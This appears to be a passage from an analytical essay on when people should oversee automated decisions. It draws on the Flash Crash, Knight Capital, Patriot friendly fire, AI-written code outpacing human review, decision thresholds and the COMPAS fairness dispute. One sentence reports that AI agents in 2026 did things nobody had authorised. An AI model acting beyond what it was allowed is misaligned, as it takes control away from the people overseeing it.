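Financial markets provide the best-documented cases. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a large American fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it held against a fall in the market. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The manager set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

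Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), later reconstructed what became known as the Flash Crash. According to their findings, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. By then, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings, including the fund manager, had sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase theirs had bought only about 50,000.

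High-speed trading firms bought the contracts at first, but they did not want to keep them and began selling them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they traded 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds after 2:45:13. That is about 1,900 a second, or nearly 500 in the quarter of a second a person needs for a simple reaction. The original program sold faster when trading volume rose, so this trading sped up its selling just as real buyers were disappearing. The price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

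At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not complete them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, more buyers had appeared and the price stabilised, then rose. The fund manager's program kept selling as the price rose, until 2:51.

The pause came at the lowest price of the day, and SEC and CFTC (2010) report that the rebound began then. The timing makes it likely that the pause helped, though one episode can't prove that the price would otherwise have kept falling. The exchange's pause did not cover individual shares, where a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45.

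People at the exchange had decided beforehand what sort of movement should stop the market, and a computer applied their rule. Nobody had to work out the cause in five seconds, which would have been impossible. Explaining the crash, which had built up in 13 minutes, took far longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the main findings to 30 September, nearly five months later. The findings did not attribute the crash to market manipulation, but in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the E-Mini that day by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. Researchers have continued to disagree about how much he and the high-speed firms contributed.

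Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, had much more time and still lost control. On 1 August 2012, while handling 212 small customer orders, its automated system sent millions of orders into the market over 45 minutes and completed more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*. That averages about 1,500 trades a second. Courthouse News, citing the same order, reports that the firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in stocks it had bought and $3.15 billion in stocks it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt.

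Forty-five minutes was long enough for Knight's staff to react, but they did not understand the fault, which came from old code on the one server, out of eight, that a technician had failed to update. Before the market opened, 97 automatic emails had mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the old code run on those too. They could intervene but lacked the information to do it well, as in Wiener's comparison with ataxia.

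If the losses built up evenly, each minute cost about $10 million. A limit that halted the system after one minute would have saved nearly all the money, whatever the fault was.

The same problem arises with the Patriot missile system, where a mistake can kill people, and so can a delay. Patriot uses radar to detect aircraft and missiles and can launch interceptors at them, either automatically or on an operator's order. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly was not working. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Ten days later, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

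In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This made some sense for a heavy missile attack, when a crew that hesitated might die. But there were few enemy missiles in 2003, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. With so many friendly aircraft passing so many batteries, even a very small rate of false identification was likely to kill somebody. A minute was long enough for the battery's operators to press a button or hold back, but the Tornado's crew depended on them finding out in that minute that the screen was wrong.

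### When there is time for each decision but not for all of them

Most organisations that use AI struggle more with volume than with urgency. A person can take six minutes over a loan application or a piece of code without causing a disaster, but the machine produces more of them than anyone can read.

Suppose a system makes 500 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes 6 minutes. Reviewing them all takes 50 hours. One person working 8 hours a day can properly review 80 decisions, which is 16 per cent of them. She could instead look at all 500 for about 58 seconds each. Reviewing every decision properly would take at least seven people, or thirteen if the system doubled its output.

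If every decision needs her approval before it takes effect, 420 are left over on the first day. After five days the backlog is 2,100, enough to keep her busy for another 26 working days even if the machine stops. The human in the loop then delays decisions, and somebody will probably press her to approve cases faster.

Whether she should read 80 decisions properly or glance at all 500 depends on what a glance can catch. Say that 10 of the 500 contain a serious error and that a six-minute review finds nine errors in ten. If she picks 80 decisions at random, she will find about 1.4 errors a day. Glancing at all 500 does better if 58 seconds is enough to find at least 15 per cent of errors. It easily could be if the errors are missing signatures, but an error that appears only when she compares page 2 with page 40 will probably get through. (This assumes that she stays attentive, which people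 often don't even when they have enough time.)

Software companies have run into this problem on a large scale. Programmers usually submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for the number of completed pull requests per engineer to double within a year, with the help of AI.

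The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. More people were also submitting code, so the total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

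| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages don't show how much the number of pull requests grew. For every 100 in the earlier period, there were 310 at the end. If the table's shares apply to those volumes, people reviewed about 211 of the 310, up from 89 of the original 100. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

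He and his colleagues found evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are weaker evidence that human review was unnecessary, because the measures miss security holes, breakdowns and code that will be hard to change in two years. The AI reviewers may also have caught the problems that people would have caught. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so another firm might get less extra output from AI.

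Open-source AI research has a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter on the code-sharing site GitHub. Since early 2024, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by about half. Comments on code with no detectable sign of AI also fell, to about the same rate as on AI-written code. Some of that code may have been AI-written without leaving a trace, but the same decline would be expected if reviewers have limited time and the growing amount of AI-written code leaves them less of it for other code.

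Programmers disagree about whether people should keep reviewing code written by AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one side that sees human review as the bottleneck stopping AI from delivering its promised gains, and another that insists people stay accountable at every step. StrongDM, a software company, tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." That policy is at least clear, whereas a company that formally requires human approval but gives each reviewer only a minute has chosen nearly the same policy without admitting it.

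### Helping people review faster

Software can speed up the reviewer's work by collecting the documents, highlighting what is unusual and summarising the rest. Suppose she spends four of her six minutes on each decision finding and reading material, and two judging it. A tool that eliminated the first four minutes would let her review 240 decisions a day instead of 80. That is still less than half of the 500, because the time she needs to judge each one would now limit her pace, just as the remaining 15 per cent of Licklider's working time would have limited his.

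More direct connections to the brain probably won't remove this limit. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink is meant to let people communicate with AI faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone could already handle. Better interfaces could greatly help people who can't speak or move, but this estimate gives no reason to expect that they would let one reviewer do the work of ten.

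The tool also changes what she is reviewing. If she reads only a summary, she can catch a bad decision that it describes accurately, but she can't see facts it leaves out. An AI that checks another AI's work can read everything, and at He and colleagues' company its coverage was 84 per cent. But if both systems tend to make the same mistakes, the check adds less than that figure suggests.

An office can hire more reviewers instead, which keeps the quality of each review but costs more every time the machine produces more. It is also much harder to expand the reviewing staff than the machine's output. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one AI coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and no company can expand its staff of experienced reviewers that quickly.

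### Slowing the machine

The alternative is to make the machine wait. The five-second halt in 2010 addressed the fast part of the problem without affecting the rest of the day's trading. Its designers applied it only when prices moved dangerously, so the market ran at full speed at other times. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a joint advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short if important news broke. Traders would then need more than five seconds to read the news and think.

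A halt needs to last long enough to serve its purpose. At Knight, a five-second pause would have achieved nothing unless the system then stayed off until somebody found the old code. Halts also harm some people, such as investors who urgently need to sell and can't.

Slowing down has a bigger downside when the problem is volume. The office with one reviewer could limit its system to 80 decisions a day so that she could examine every one properly, but 420 people would then have to wait. That delay may be acceptable for optional software features, but for emergency payments it may do more harm than the errors she would have caught. In other cases, people can't control how much time they have. A Patriot crew that delays its launch has no way to slow the missile it thinks is coming.

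People have also proposed slowing the development of AI itself. Wiener had already questioned, in the same 1960 article, the "naive assumption" that it is always better to rush ahead with new powers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a detailed case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, coordinate the pace of progress among themselves and support cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about the need for pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. An Anthropic researcher resigned that month, warning that AI could kill everyone, according to NDTV. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, ETV Bharat reported.

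The case for a slower pace comes from Wiener, who argued that people's understanding of a machine has to keep up with what it can do if they are to prevent disasters. In 2026 several companies reported that AI agents had done things nobody had authorised. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, which shows that a developer can slow down, at least briefly. The main drawback is that useful results arrive later, including any that would save lives. A company that slows down alone may also let a less careful rival overtake it, which makes coordination the hard part of Amodei's proposal. The evaluators are easier to arrange, but they do not slow development by themselves. It is also unclear how long a slowdown would have to last, because nobody knows how much time researchers need to understand systems that keep changing.

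### Settling the purpose beforehand

People can also do their thinking before the machine starts. Wiener proposed this for fast and irrevocable machines, and it is the only one of the three options that takes no time while the machine is running, but somebody has to foresee what will matter. The fund manager's program in 2010 followed its settings and sold a fixed share of the trading volume. It kept selling through the crash because nobody had set it to account for price.

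Writing down a complete purpose is very hard, but setting a limit takes less foresight. A firm can set its trading system to stop after a certain loss without predicting which piece of code will fail. US regulators already required something like this when Knight's system went wrong. Their market access rule demands controls against erroneous orders and against orders that exceed preset credit and capital limits, according to Mondaq's summary. In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate safeguards (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale's advice to other brokers includes controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally (*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*).

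Setting such a limit means weighing the risk of halting needlessly against the risk of letting a real fault run. Suppose that a needless one-minute halt costs a broker $200,000 in lost business and that a real fault costs $10 million a minute. If p is the probability that the fault is real, halting a minute earlier saves p × $10 million on average and wastes (1 − p) × $200,000, so it is worth halting whenever p is above about 2 per cent. The firm's managers can work out that threshold the week before, when they have time to argue about the figures, but not while the system is making 1,500 trades a second.

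The firm can easily compare the two mistakes because both cost it money. A Patriot commander would have to weigh the lives of a friendly aircrew against those of the people a real missile might hit. Officers who settle this before a battle may plan for the wrong conditions. Rules that suited a mass missile attack were dangerous when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. Officers therefore need to revise their advance decisions when circumstances change, which takes time, though far less than approving every launch.

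Wiener worried most about machines that learn their policy by practising. He thought armies might one day use war games to train a machine to decide when to launch nuclear weapons, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could learn to win on points at the cost of national survival. Because more practice would reinforce this mistake, the designers would have to decide what counts as winning before training began.

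## Which parts of a decision depend on human values?

Suppose a computer could predict the future perfectly. A woman with incurable cancer learns from it that with chemotherapy she will live for fourteen months and feel ill for most of them, and that without it she will live for nine months in fairly good health. More data would not help her, because she has to decide whether five extra months are worth that much illness. Wiener wanted people to settle questions of this kind before they started a fast machine.

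A perfect prediction settles easier cases. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. The bank refuses a payment it knows is fraudulent and approves one it knows is genuine. Everyone agrees which choice is better in each case, so nobody has to work out how much better. If the bank is unsure, it might turn away an honest customer or pay a thief, so it needs to know how bad each mistake would be.

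### From a probability to an action

Take a doctor deciding whether to order an unpleasant test for a disease that the patient has with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless test (a "false positive") and C_FN the cost of missing the disease (a "false negative"), each compared with making the right choice for that patient. Testing is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Not testing is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The doctor should test when not testing would cost at least as much:

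p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

This rearranges to:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The decision threshold is the chance of disease above which a doctor orders the test, and it depends on how bad the doctor thinks each mistake is. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless test, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 0.5. Two doctors may therefore accept the same machine's estimate that a patient has a 20 per cent chance of the disease and still make different decisions. The doctor who thinks a miss is nine times as bad orders the test, while the doctor who thinks the mistakes are equally bad does not.

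A better machine would make such disagreements rarer. If it could use more information to move the patient's probability to 2 per cent or 90 per cent, both doctors would make the same decision. Their values lead them to different decisions only when the probability is between 10 and 50 per cent.

Doctors have had this method since 1980, when Pauker and Kassirer published *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, because a doctor can often test before treating. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. The thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, and on how much good or harm the treatment does.

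The original method did not explicitly include the patient's own values. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, added them and applied the result to people who have already had a blood clot. Anticoagulant drugs prevent further clots but can cause serious bleeding. In their version, a patient should keep taking the drug if her risk of another clot without it is above

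(relative badness of a bleed × risk of a bleed) / (share of clots the drug prevents)

Suppose a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 per cent of patients and prevents 80 per cent of clots. A patient who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad should take it if her risk of a clot is above 2.5 per cent. A patient who thinks a bleed is four times as bad should take it only if her risk is above 10 per cent. If both have a 5 per cent risk, the first should take the drug and the second should not. Many guidelines class a five-year risk above 30 per cent as high and one of 3 per cent or less as low, and Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how these figures were calculated. A patient who reads "low risk" on a form can easily take it for a medical finding, although it may include someone else's opinion of how bad bleeding is.

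The formula can also be used to work out the values a threshold implies. Anyone who acts at a threshold t is treating a missed case as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless action. If Britain's benefits office investigated every advance with at least a 10 per cent chance of fraud, it would be treating a missed fraud as nine times as bad as delaying an honest claimant. If a missed fraud costs the average advance of about £570, the office would be treating the delay as equivalent to a loss of about £63, even if no official had thought about that figure. An engineer who leaves a program's cutoff at 0.5 because that was the default has in effect decided that both mistakes are equally bad.

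Agrawal and colleagues call the two parts of such a decision prediction and judgment. In their model, a person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world θ, and receives a payoff u(x, θ). Prediction gives her better probabilities for θ. Judgment is finding out u, which economists usually treat as known. A radiology program might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Somebody still has to work out how good or bad it would be, in each case, to do a biopsy or to do nothing.

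Economists have found that better prediction generally makes judgment more valuable, as long as judgment is not too difficult. Better prediction helps people tell cases apart, so they can treat each differently instead of all alike, but only if they know what the outcomes are worth. However, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that better prediction can also lower the return on some kinds of judgment, and that people will hand some decisions to a machine even though a person's input would have improved them. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), the same economists discuss a call centre where AI raised the output of novices by 34 per cent. They think novices gained so much because the AI predicted the best reply to a customer, which novices could not do well themselves, and because little was at stake, so weighing up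 different mistakes mattered less.

"Judgment" in these papers covers more than normative judgement. To work out what a wrongful refusal costs, a bank needs to know how many customers then close their accounts, which a machine can predict. But the bank needs normative judgement to decide how much a customer's embarrassment should count if it costs the bank nothing. The 2019 paper also assumed that an AI had no way of working out people's values. That assumption looks weaker now that a language model can read everything a patient has written about her wishes and guess what she would want. But the guess is still a prediction, and she can disagree with it or change her mind.

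### When fairness aims conflict

Giving each of the two kinds of mistake the same weight for everybody oversimplifies the problem, because the mistakes may affect one group more than another. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a program from the American company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for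 both groups, since about the same share of people who received it reoffended. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, found that the individual scores also meant about the same thing for both groups.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that 51 per cent of the black defendants had reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white ones. She then showed that four quantities constrain one another in any group:

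FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here b is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the group with the higher base rate must have a higher FPR.

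This is easier to see in a hypothetical example with 1,000 defendants from each group, who reoffend at their group's real rate. The program rates 60 per cent of reoffenders high risk, and 60 per cent of its high-risk ratings are correct.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend, with a high-risk rating | 306 | 234 |
| All high-risk ratings | 510 | 390 |
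| High-risk rating, but do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 42% (204 of 490) | 26% (156 of 610) |

Nothing in this example treats race as evidence, yet among defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, black defendants are rated high-risk far more often than white defendants. If a high-risk rating meant three years in prison and a low-risk rating meant one, the black defendants in this group would serve nearly four months longer on average than the white defendants.

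Northpointe could aim for equal error rates instead. Suppose it adjusted the program to give a high-risk rating to a third of non-reoffenders and 60 per cent of reoffenders in each group. A high-risk rating would then mean a 65 per cent chance of reoffending for a black defendant but only 54 per cent for a white one, so courts would be treating white defendants as dangerous on weaker evidence.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions:

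- Of the people in each group who receive a given probability, that proportion should really reoffend.
- Non-reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups.
- Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to scores from any source, so a court can't escape the conflict by replacing the program with a judge's own estimates. Perfect prediction would end this dispute, but a court would still have to decide how long to imprison a man who was certain to reoffend.

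Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend which condition to give up, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The choice depends partly on what happens to people with high scores. American probation officers use a different tool, the PCRA, to decide who needs help staying out of trouble, so a high score there can be a benefit, and the people who lose out are those the tool overlooks. The choice also depends on what the data record. "Reoffending" in these studies usually means a new arrest, and if the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the base rates partly reflect how each group is policed.

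Even without the question of race, people would have to choose a cutoff. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk, while some critics thought 7 was more suitable. Chouldechova found that the error rates were still unequal at 7. She added that a cutoff that high fits badly with published estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. By the threshold formula, a ratio of 2.6 means acting when the chance of reoffending reaches 28 per cent, and a ratio of 15 means acting at about 6 per cent. A defendant with a 20 per cent chance would therefore face action at a ratio of 15 but not at 2.6.

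### Why leave the choice to people?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the most uncompromising answer. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences into questions, and he was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, perhaps correct ones, but objected that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept", as Berry quotes him in *The Limits of Computation*. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, he distinguished deciding, a computation that somebody can program, from choosing, which takes judgement and can include things like emotions.

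*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain. On this view, a computer that had never felt anything could store the fact that torture is wrong without understanding how much it matters. The philosopher Martin Peterson argues in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025) that AI can mimic human decisions but is not a moral agent.

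This may well be true, but it proves less than Weizenbaum wanted. The Oxford essay concedes that a computer's decisions need not be morally worse. Someone waiting for a kidney might reasonably prefer a fair allocation by a program that understands nothing to an unfair one by a surgeon who understands suffering. People who have felt pain can also choose the weights the program applies.

Other arguments for human control, such as legitimacy, do not depend on what a computer can understand. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions competently, but only one of them has been elected to do so. Similarly, a legislature or a court has some authority to decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, and Northpointe has none, however good its statisticians are. This is a strong argument about who must authorise the weights. It applies to an unauthorised engineer as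 much as to a machine, and it is compatible with an authorised body letting a program apply weights it has approved.

Accountability is another part of a decision that depends on human values. Weizenbaum wrote in 1972 that when no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. A court can't usefully punish a program, but it can hold the program's owner responsible, as it holds a carmaker responsible for faulty brakes. Accountability therefore requires a person or an organisation to be responsible for each decision, but it doesn't require a person to make each one. A clerk who signs whatever appears on the screen, with no real power over the result, provides very little accountability.

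People affected by a decision also need reasons. If a judge explains a sentence, the defendant can see which fact or principle to challenge. A risk score of 8 doesn't show that. A program can print a fuller explanation, but this helps only if the explanation describes what produced the result. Reasons matter even more for value judgements than for predictions, because no later event will show that a cost ratio of nine was correct and a ratio of four was wrong. The duty to give reasons therefore rules out both opaque programs and one-line refusals by officials.

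### Moor's demand for evidence

The philosopher James Moor thought Weizenbaum had declared the matter settled far too early. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) argued that people should investigate, case by case, whether a computer is competent to make a certain kind of decision.

Moor proposed two sorts of evidence for judging a decision-maker. For decisions with a clear standard, such as which horse to bet on, a track record is enough, and a gambler who keeps winning doesn't need to explain his choices. When the standard is fuzzy, as when a professor grades essays, there is no clear record of right and wrong answers, so people have to examine the justifications. Moor's example was MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In an early evaluation, experts found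 its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

Weizenbaum argued that computers are outsiders to human life and so must "always and necessarily" decide on inappropriate grounds. Moor replied that an outsider may lack information without lacking competence. A computer will never have a bacterial infection, for example, but it may be very good at deciding how to treat one. He thought it at least conceivable that a computer could justify its legal decisions as well as any judge, with detailed precedents and perhaps a superb theory of justice. His reply refutes the claim that computers must always decide on inappropriate grounds, but it doesn't show that any existing machine is good enough to judge legal cases.

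Moor's demand for evidence also applies to people who trust computers too easily. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to dismiss a fifth of its staff, when the computer had only identified the fifth who had joined most recently. He wrote that "the computer says so" should not be accepted as a reason until somebody has rigorously tested the computer's competence in the matter.

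He rejected three simple rules for limiting computers: that they should never make decisions people want to make, decisions people can make better, or decisions people cannot override. He challenged the third by imagining that computers drove cars much more safely than people, and that accidents soared whenever a person took over. He argued that it would then be better not to let people take over. The only rule he kept was that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or how to prioritize them. People judge a computer's decisions by those goals, and they have no further standard for judging a change in the goals themselves.

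ProPublica and Northpointe evaluated COMPAS using the same records but disagreed about what made a score good. More testing could have measured how well the program met each standard, but it could not have determined which standard to use. Under Moor's own rule, people should decide that.

Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that Moor's rule cannot keep computers away from values, because values are intertwined with the decisions that computers make. The threshold formula supports her objection, since every program that turns a probability into an action applies some ratio of costs. The rule still holds in a weaker form, in which computers apply values but people choose and check them. Even this is hard when a program has learned from thousands of past decisions, because it may copy the priorities of the people who made them, and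 nobody may ever have written those priorities down.

### Inconsistent judges and popular machines

Having people weigh the values is awkward because they do it so inconsistently. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a study in which 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 of them. A real defendant's sentence therefore depends partly on which judge he happens to get.

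A computer could remove that luck. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges* considers one that always gives the same decision on the same facts. The essay excludes programs that imitate judicial discretion, and notes that a programmer could imitate it simply by adding a random-number generator.

Inconsistency among judges is a strong argument against leaving human judging as it is, but people want more from a court than consistency. A program with a badly chosen threshold makes the same mistake about everybody, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people who come before her. Some of the disagreement among judges is error, like the unsteadiness that let simple formulas beat the people they copied, but some probably reflects different views about what prison is for. A program can't resolve that second kind of disagreement without adopting one of the views, and somebody has to decide which. Once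 a legislature has decided, it can also make human judges more consistent by giving them a guideline.

Recent experiments raise the possibility that machines are also good at moral reasoning itself. In a 2024 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by people with ones from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, without knowing which were which. They rated the model's answers higher on nearly every measure, including trustworthiness. In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral and more thoughtful than advice from the ethics columnist of The New York Times.

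By Moor's standard this is real evidence, because the question is fuzzy and people were judging the justifications. But it is limited, because readers may reward clear and sympathetic writing as much as sound reasoning, and they had nothing to lose if the advice was bad. The studies show that many people find a machine's moral advice worth hearing, which is a good reason to let an official consult a machine before setting a threshold. They do not show that the public would accept a machine setting the threshold itself, since a defendant can't ignore his sentence the way a reader can ignore an advice column.

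### Before, during or after

People can bring their values into a machine's decisions before the machine starts, while it handles each case, or after it has decided, and each option has a different weakness.

A hospital committee that sets its software to recommend a test at a 10 per cent chance of disease has made a value judgment before any patient arrives. The committee has time to debate the threshold, can publish its reasons and can treat everyone alike. According to Agrawal and colleagues, this is how automation becomes possible, since people can encode their judgment in the machine once they know the best action in each situation. But the committee cannot know the individual patients, so someone who dreads the test gets the same recommendation as someone who dreads the disease, unless the software was designed to ask. The committee also has to foresee what will matter, as do the people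 who set limits for a trading system.

Developers can leave a model's rules loose, which may help it cope with cases that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as quoted by the Prindle Institute, generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". But nobody can look up in advance how such a model will weigh a missed disease against a needless test, whereas they could look up a written threshold.

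Reviewing each case lets a person notice what the rule left out. A doctor can ask the patient how she feels about bleeding, and a benefits officer can see that a claimant has no food in the house. But case-by-case review takes time and makes decisions less consistent. If one reviewer acts on risks above 10 per cent and another only on risks above 50 per cent, they will treat the same 20 per cent risk in opposite ways, and neither may realise that she has a threshold. Agrawal and colleagues tentatively suggest saving human judgment for situations that are neither very common nor very rare. People already know what to do in common situations and can program the machine to do it, while in the rarest ones the machine can only fall back on a safe default. This makes economic sense, but a rare case can be the one where a default does the most damage.

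Appeals require less human work because people review only disputed decisions. They come too late to prevent irreversible harm, such as months already spent in prison. They also depend on the person knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to fight it. If an office wrongly refuses 100 people and 10 of them appeal, even a perfect appeal system leaves 90 mistakes uncorrected.

Appeals also give a lopsided picture of the mistakes. Honest claimants whom the office refuses may complain, but fraudsters whom it pays never will. In medicine the opposite may be true, since patients eventually find out if a doctor missed their cancer, while those who had a needless test are usually just relieved. An organisation that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will tend to shift it in favour of whichever side complains, even if the original balance was right.

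A single appeal also can't reveal a problem like the one in Broward County. A defendant can show that his own record contains an error, but he can't tell from his own case that, among people who don't reoffend, the program gives high scores far more often to his group than to another. ProPublica needed thousands of records to find that out. If a judge lowers one defendant's score, the program still scores the next defendant the same way.

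## Do people and machines decide better together than either alone?

People may not make a decision more accurate, even if they should choose the values behind it. Experimenters can test this by comparing how well people do a task alone, how well the machine does it alone, and how well people do it with the machine. On average, people do better with the machine than without it, but the two together do worse than the better of the two alone.

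### The average of 106 experiments

The main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. They looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 and kept only those that reported how well the person and the machine each did alone and how well they did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons because many tried several arrangements or measured success in several ways.

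Some experiments measured the percentage of correct answers and others measured the size of an error, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the pair's average score minus the baseline's average score, divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. If people average 60 points alone and 65 with the machine, and the standard deviation is 10, then g is about 0.5. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative g means the pair did worse than the baseline.

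The baseline for augmentation is the person alone, and the baseline for synergy is the person or the machine, whichever did better alone on average in that experiment.

| | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| Machine better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
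| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

(In the last row both columns use the same baseline, the person. They differ slightly because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each column.)

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 means the average person with a machine would beat about 74 per cent of people without one. The loss of 0.23 against the better of the person or the machine alone is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.39 to −0.07) excludes zero.

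The synergy baseline is demanding, because an organisation has to know whether its staff or its software is better before it can choose between them. The pairs beat the worse of the two by 1.14 on average, so they usually performed somewhere between the two. A manager who doesn't know which is better can therefore use the pair to avoid relying on the worse one. Once she has tested both, she will usually get more accurate decisions by using the better one alone.

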